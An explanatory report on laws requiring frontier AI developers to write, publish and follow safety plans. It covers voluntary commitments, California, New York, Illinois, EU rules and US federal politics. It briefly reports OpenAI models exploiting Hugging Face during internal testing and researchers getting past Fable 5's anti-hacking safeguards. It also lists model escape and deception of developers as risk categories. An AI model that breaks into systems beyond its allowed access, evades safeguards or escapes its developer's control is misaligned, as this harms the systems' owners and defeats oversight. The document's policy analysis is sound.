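# Legal Requirements for Frontier AI Safety Plans and the Race to Release

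## What a safety plan is and what the law could require of it

A frontier AI safety plan is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model states which severe risks it tests for, what safeguards it will apply and when it will hold a model back. The term covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Statutes use the terms "frontier AI framework" or "safety and security protocol" for the same kind of document.

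The first plans appeared in 2023, when no statute required them. Several governments have since written parts of them into law, and people who follow the industry disagree about the effects of the remaining gaps. One worry is a race to release, in which each developer shortens its safety work because it expects to fall behind rivals otherwise. People who worry about this tend to want a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds all competitors at once. Whether they are right depends on how companies behave and on what the law already requires of them, which varies widely from place to place.

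### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because the frontier moves, any rule about frontier models has to define them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines a frontier model by ability, as one that matches or exceeds what the most advanced models can do. Statutes usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before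 training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which California defines by annual revenue above $500 million.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In post-training, the developer alternates between refining the model, often by rewarding good answers, and testing it until satisfied with the results. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer then adds the parts that make the model usable, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content.

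*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the next stage deployment and distinguishes internal deployment, for the developer's own use, from external deployment, for customers or the public. In ordinary speech, "release" means only the external kind. At release the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. By then its staff may have worked with the model for some time.

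### What a plan contains

Twelve companies had published safety plans by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such plans in 2023.

A plan starts from a short list of risks. Most of the twelve plans cover help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and half cover AI that automates AI research. Some add manipulation, or models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the plan calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine of the twelve plans have such thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Thresholds are mostly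 defined in words, so someone has to judge whether a test result amounts to "meaningful help". Bengio and colleagues observe that plans of this kind typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

The plans have two main kinds of safeguard. Eleven include measures against theft of the model's weights, and all twelve include measures against misuse once people can use the model, such as filters and monitoring. The plans differ most in their conditions for halting. Nine said when the company would stop a deployment, and eight said when it would stop development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for stopping deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for stopping development, and Cohere had neither. These counts are now out of date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports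 that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development.

The rest of a plan is procedural and covers how often to test, who oversees the work, and how to amend the plan. Only seven of the twelve plans commit to testing in a way that brings out a model's full ability. This matters because a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

The writer Karnofsky used the term "if-then commitments" for commitments that tie safeguards to thresholds. Zhang and colleagues quote his general form: "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place".

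OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to deploy it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal.

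In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. For the "then" part, OpenAI began to tighten security around the model, with isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also monitored Astra's actions during training and evaluation, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

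The trigger was a failure to rule the ability out, which is a more cautious test than requiring proof that the model has it. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the first tests and decided what the results meant, although it said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations for further testing. An external audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its plan or meets a standard, would take some of that judgement away from the company. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised audits of this kind as of February 2026.

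### How the plans began

Before there were safety plans, companies made public promises that no statute required. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight commitments. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, begins with red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises concerned research on social risks and the use of AI on problems such as climate change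 and cancer.

The detailed terms narrowed the commitments considerably. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the red-teaming programme was for "major public releases". The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more firms signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so that a company well behind the leaders would still have models to test. Apple joined in July 2024.

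The commitments had two larger gaps. First, the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to deploy, as *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word. Second, nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), points out.

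Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023.

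The Seoul commitments, announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments in May 2024, spread this approach to the rest of the industry. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. The strongest commitment was not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Governments were to have some say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but each company set its own and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why.

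### Five things a law can demand

A legislature that wants more than promises has several options, and to say that a safety plan is "required" can mean any of them. In rising order, a law can demand that a developer:

1. Have a plan. The developer must write one, but it can keep the document to itself and a regulator can check little beyond the fact that it exists.
2. Publish the plan. Outsiders can now compare companies and notice when one of them quietly weakens a threshold.
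3. Follow the plan. This is own-plan enforcement, a rule that penalises a developer for breaking the plan it wrote itself. The company still chooses the content.
4. Meet an outside minimum. A legal minimum, or baseline standard, is one that every covered developer must meet, whatever its own plan says.
5. Obtain permission. The developer may not train or release a model until a public authority has agreed.

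California's statute covers the first three in a single phrase, requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The penalty for breaking one's own framework can reach $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. But a precise, strict plan exposes the developer to penalties that a vague one avoids, so a cautious lawyer may advise vagueness. An outside minimum removes some of that incentive, because a developer can't lower it by writing a weaker plan.

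The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a few minimums of this sort. For example, signatories must secure their models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in the Act that the Code covers, and must show that it complies some other way.

China's rules are the nearest example of requiring permission. Since 2023 they have required providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that the assessment deals mainly with content and security, and only marginally with catastrophic risks. A law can therefore rank high on the scale without being strict about severe risks. The scale measures how much of the decision the law takes away from the developer,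 and a permit with lax conditions could well do less for safety than a demanding minimum standard.

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a frontier developer to have a safety plan, though some laws elsewhere do. States are legislating in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December. Members of both parties back bills for a compulsory framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Congress has not passed one. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January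 2027. In the EU, the binding duties for the largest models became enforceable in August 2026. A developer that falls below the compute and revenue thresholds, or operates outside these markets, may still have no legal duty to have a plan.

### Why release is late for a duty to begin

Release is a convenient point at which to impose a legal duty because it is public and easy to date, but much of the danger can come earlier. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Engineers also have to run a model with tools and code to find out what it can do, and a model that is good at breaking into systems may break into one during these tests.

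In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that it had paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. All of these measures applied inside the company, and a law whose duties began at release would not have required any of them. Such a law would also never cover a model that a developer kept for its own staff, for instance to speed up its research.

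Some existing texts do not fully cover models before release. Amazon promises not to "deploy" a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores company plans, finds it unclear whether that word includes internal use. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to lighter evaluations at points during development, but a model that never goes on the market is harder to cover. California comes closest to covering internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The company still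 decides whether to keep using the model, within whatever limits its own plan sets.

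## How to tell whether a developer must have a safety plan

Whether a developer must have a safety plan depends on where it trains or offers its model, how much compute went into the model, how much revenue the company had the year before, and whether the model is being trained, used internally or released. Checking these in order saves work, because location determines which laws can apply and compute then rules out nearly every company.

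A company that only uses, hosts or builds products on somebody else's model usually does not need a safety plan. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that such companies are not frontier developers under New York's law. The California and Illinois definitions also cover only those who train a frontier model. The EU has some light transparency duties for companies that retrain a frontier model for further uses, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS.

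### Place

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This would include a model that a company trains in a New York data centre but doesn't offer to anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary is narrower, mentioning only models made available in New York. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state so far as they do academic research on AI.

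Illinois uses similar wording for one of its duties, filing a disclosure statement. California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, so its text does not settle how far it applies to a developer with no business in the state. In the EU, the strictest duties apply to any company that deploys a large enough model in the EU market, as Kodama and Chen explain.

### Compute

All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would not count, even if its training exceeded the compute threshold.

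The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model.

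Under the California and New York definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't yet used that many. The definitions count the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a small firm that downloads a very large model and does a little fine-tuning doesn't seem to become a frontier developer.

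The EU threshold, 10^25, is ten times lower. It is also more flexible, because the European AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or grant a waiver to a company whose model is above it.

### Revenue

In the three states, only a "large" frontier developer must have a plan, meaning one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A start-up that belongs to a giant technology company is therefore large even if it has never sold anything. Taking money from a minority investor does not by itself make a start-up large.

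The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as large starting in January 2027. The EU duties have no equivalent test.

### Stage

For a large developer that passes these tests, the duties fall at different points in a model's life.

| Law | Once training starts | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
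| California SB 53 | Published plan | Risk summaries to the state | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published plan and a filed disclosure statement | Risk summaries to the state | Transparency report |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Filed disclosure statement; published plan from 2028 | Risk summaries to the state | Transparency report |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | For signatories, security measures and lighter evaluations | Little, if the model never goes on the market | Full evaluation, risk assessment and safeguards |

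Under the state laws, releasing a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. So giving an outside tester access doesn't trigger the release duties.

The transparency report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may publish it at the moment of release, so the public has no time to read it and object beforehand.

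### California

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. CSIS put the start at January 2027, but the enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no delayed start for developers. Its 2027 dates apply to state bodies, such as the Office of Emergency Services, which must begin reporting annually on safety incidents.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and a California statute that doesn't specify a start date ordinarily takes effect on the following 1 January. The law firms Goodwin and Latham & Watkins also give 1 January 2026 as the effective date, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) respectively.

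The plan has to address ten topics, including how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of its own internal use. But the statute only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It doesn't specify any thresholds, tests or security levels. A developer that never used outside evaluators could apparently meet that requirement by saying so. SB 53 therefore reaches only the third step of the five-step scale, own-plan enforcement.

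The plan also needs to cover only catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. A frontier model must be liable to contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
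- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. If a model helped human hackers do $2 billion of damage, but the hackers directed the attack throughout, the case would seem to fall outside it.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, so a company with enough revenue needs a safety plan from that day. No state official has to approve the plan before training begins.

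SB 53 doesn't require an external audit. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. The final text leaves the use of evaluators up to the developer and requires only disclosure.

SB 53 places lighter duties on frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which CSIS overlooks when it describes the law as covering only companies above it. These developers must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against risk staff who report a serious danger. The law's civil penalties, however, apply only to large developers.

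### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law, so a summary written in 2025 may well describe rules that never took effect. An earlier version, for example, had a threshold based on training cost. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

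New York's ten topics are the same as California's, but its plans must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, which will partly determine what the extra words require. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, including a duty to send it the plans. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act requires no external audit and is on the third step, like SB 53.

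New York adds a condition that applies before training. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement works more like company registration than like permission, the fifth step. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office can ask for more information, but the statute gives it no express power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

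Illinois legislators adopted the same basic design and added an audit in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins give the date as 7 July, but Dougherty (2026) covered the signing on the 6th for Capitol News Illinois, with a photograph of the ceremony.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write, publish and follow a plan begins on 1 January 2028. During 2027, large developers must already file a disclosure statement, send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments and publish transparency reports. Those reports must summarise assessments made under a plan that Illinois does not yet require. This mismatch will probably matter little, since nearly all these companies will need a plan under California or New York law.

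The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying or require the review to take place on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

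The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on plans, transparency reports and risk summaries. That section requires the developer to follow its plan, so the audit covers what the developer did as well as what it published, but not whether the plan is strict enough. Illinois will therefore also be at the third step, but with better evidence of whether companies follow their plans. Auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

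Illinois also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits.

### The EU

The EU's AI Act sets out the required safety work first and deals with the written plan later. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's top tier, must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act therefore reaches the fourth step, a minimum set from outside the company, though it is loosely worded. CSIS points out that the Act leaves detailed compliance measures for these duties to the Code of Practice.

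The requirement for a plan comes from the Code. All the frameworks that CSIS compared, including the Code, require developers to write and publish a safety plan, though sometimes only in redacted or summarised form. The Code also covers a wider set of risks than the state laws, including harmful manipulation.

Signatories to the Code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They should test each new frontier model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, which could affect a launch date. A signatory can do without them if the model is similarly safe to an existing one or if it can't find suitable experts. The evaluators test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor will check the company's compliance. The Act itself requires evaluation but lets the developer do it internally.

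Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen explain that it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A non-signatory doesn't strictly need a document called a safety plan, but it would struggle to show compliance without something very similar.

Neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to get approval before training a model, and their duties largely do not apply to models that are not on the EU market.

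### Three developers compared

Suppose three developers have no affiliates and one model each, which they offer in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The compute totals include post-training, and the revenue is for the preceding calendar year.

| Where | A: 2 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion | B: 6 × 10^25 operations, $5 billion | C: 3 × 10^26 operations, $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since 1 January 2026 | Must publish and follow a plan | No plan | No plan; lighter duties |
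| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Must publish and follow a plan | No plan | No plan; lighter duties |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2028 | Must publish and follow a plan, with a yearly audit | No plan | No plan; lighter duties |
| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | Top-tier duties; plan under the Code | Top-tier duties; plan under the Code | Top-tier duties; plan under the Code |

Developer A is the company the state legislators had in mind. California law already prohibits it from training its model without a safety plan, and New York law will do the same from January.

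Developer B has just as much money, but its model's training compute falls short of 10^26 operations. Under these three laws, B may train and release the model without a plan or a transparency report, and it needn't report safety incidents. Only the EU rules affect it, and B could avoid those by staying out of the EU market. If B then used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and B would need a plan.

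Developer C has the largest model of the three developers, but it may train that model without a plan under all three states' laws. It must still publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. C's position would change immediately if a company with $5 billion in revenue took control of it, because the two companies' revenues would be counted together. If C instead grew past $500 million in revenue during 2027, it would need a plan in all three states from January 2028, and its Illinois audit duty would start 90 days after it qualified.

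### What the compute threshold catches

Developer B resembles real companies more closely than the legislators probably expected. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute goes into models, had found only three models above 10^26 operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, a range covered by the EU's top-tier duties but not by the state laws. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

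Those figures are outside estimates, but Anthropic's chief science officer gave more direct evidence in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high.

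SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because it applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. One model above the threshold is enough, whether or not the company ever releases it, and the definition has no time limit. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above the threshold. Kodama and Chen name Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI and xAI as developers under California and EU rules, which is more plausible than a list based only on estimates for released models. Anthropic's status in Illinois is slightly less clear, because the definition there uses the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model.

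Even when SB 53 covers a company, it does not cover the company's smaller models. The safety plan, transparency reports, incident reports and internal risk summaries it requires all concern frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without having to publish a transparency report on it under SB 53, even if it were the most capable model on the market. If the company published a system card anyway, it would do so by choice or because of the EU rules.

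California's whistleblower rules are an exception because they refer to the developer's foundation models, a category with no compute threshold. The statute therefore also protects a risk employee at a covered company who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller model.

Ranking models by compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. IT之家 relayed scores from an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's o3 scored 149, yet GPT-4.5 is on Epoch's list of models above 10^26 and o3 is not. By those figures, the threshold covers only the weaker model. Post-training explains much of the difference in ability between them. The state laws include post-training compute in the total, but a total can't account for how much ability a developer gets from each operation, which changes as methods improve.

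Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a related gap. The state definitions do not expressly count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed that provision. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, but the duties for each release may not apply to the smaller one.

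By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Any change would need a new law, whereas the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model itself. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At present they mostly can't, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals. From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will be the simplest place to check whether a company accepts that it is covered.

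## Why no federal statute requires a plan

Congress has never required frontier developers to have a safety plan. Presidents Biden and Trump dealt with the most capable models through executive orders, export controls and voluntary agreements, none of which required a plan. Since 2025 the main obstacle in Congress has been disagreement over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Industry groups want one national rulebook, while many Democrats and state legislators want the stricter state laws to survive. Doubt about what to require and fear of falling behind China have also been obstacles at times.

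### Biden's reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the state laws later adopted. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

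The order required companies to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their red-teaming results. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests the company had run on topics such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. But the order did not require companies to set a capability threshold or decide in advance what they would do after a bad result. It therefore did not reach the first step on the five-step scale, which is having a plan.

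Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, so he did not need a vote in Congress. Trump was also able to revoke the order without a vote, and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to the trade news site CIO Dive.

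### California's veto

While Biden's order was in force, California came close to enacting a much stronger law. SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to publish safety protocols and submit to external audits, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They would also have had to send their plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Some observers saw the bill as a possible blueprint for a national law, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

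Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was to the threshold that limited the bill to the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do. He was concerned for the industry too, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

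Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more public disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which he signed that September, followed much of this advice. It dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and oversight board, and it penalises companies for breaching the duties it sets rather than for the harm their models cause.

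SB 53 kept the 10^26 compute threshold, so Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to the law he signed. Kaplan has disclosed that some of the most capable Claude models used less compute than that, which suggests the objection was correct. Newsom probably accepted SB 53 because it imposed lighter duties.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and blamed Congress for its "continuing paralysis" on technology, according to Legal Dive. Wiener's claim was slightly overstated because Biden's reporting rule was still in force, but it became true within four months.

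### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the debate in Washington moved from what developers should do to whether states could regulate them. The House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, had argued that the moratorium could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and artists.

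The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so senators who wanted almost any kind of AI rule had a reason to oppose it. But the vote did not show how many of them would accept preemption as part of a federal safety law.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes among its reasons that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and that Colorado's might force models to give false answers. At the signing, Trump talked about China. He said that the race would have only one winner and that companies could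 not manage if they needed approval from 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI regulations has to persuade judges. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that it can sue on the grounds, among others, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. The second argument looks weak against a law like SB 53, because there is no federal rule on safety plans for it to conflict with.

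The Justice Department's main intervention under this policy concerned a different kind of law, a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against the statute, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the statute in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on another theory, that state AI laws are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Neither effort had produced a court ruling on preemption by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

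Political pressure may have achieved more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

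### Federal control without a statute

While opposing state rules, the administration became more involved in the release of models, starting with existing testing agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and several other companies joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results.

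In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. This changed the White House's view of the risks, and officials drafted an order on reviewing such models before release. An early version allowed up to 90 days for the review, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long. Trump called off a planned signing because he worried that the order would be too burdensome, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

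The final order asked developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Classified tests of hacking ability would determine which models the order covered. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. The law and policy site Just Security argues that Trump could not have created one by this order alone, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

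Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things. A White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of trying to get the company to cooperate.

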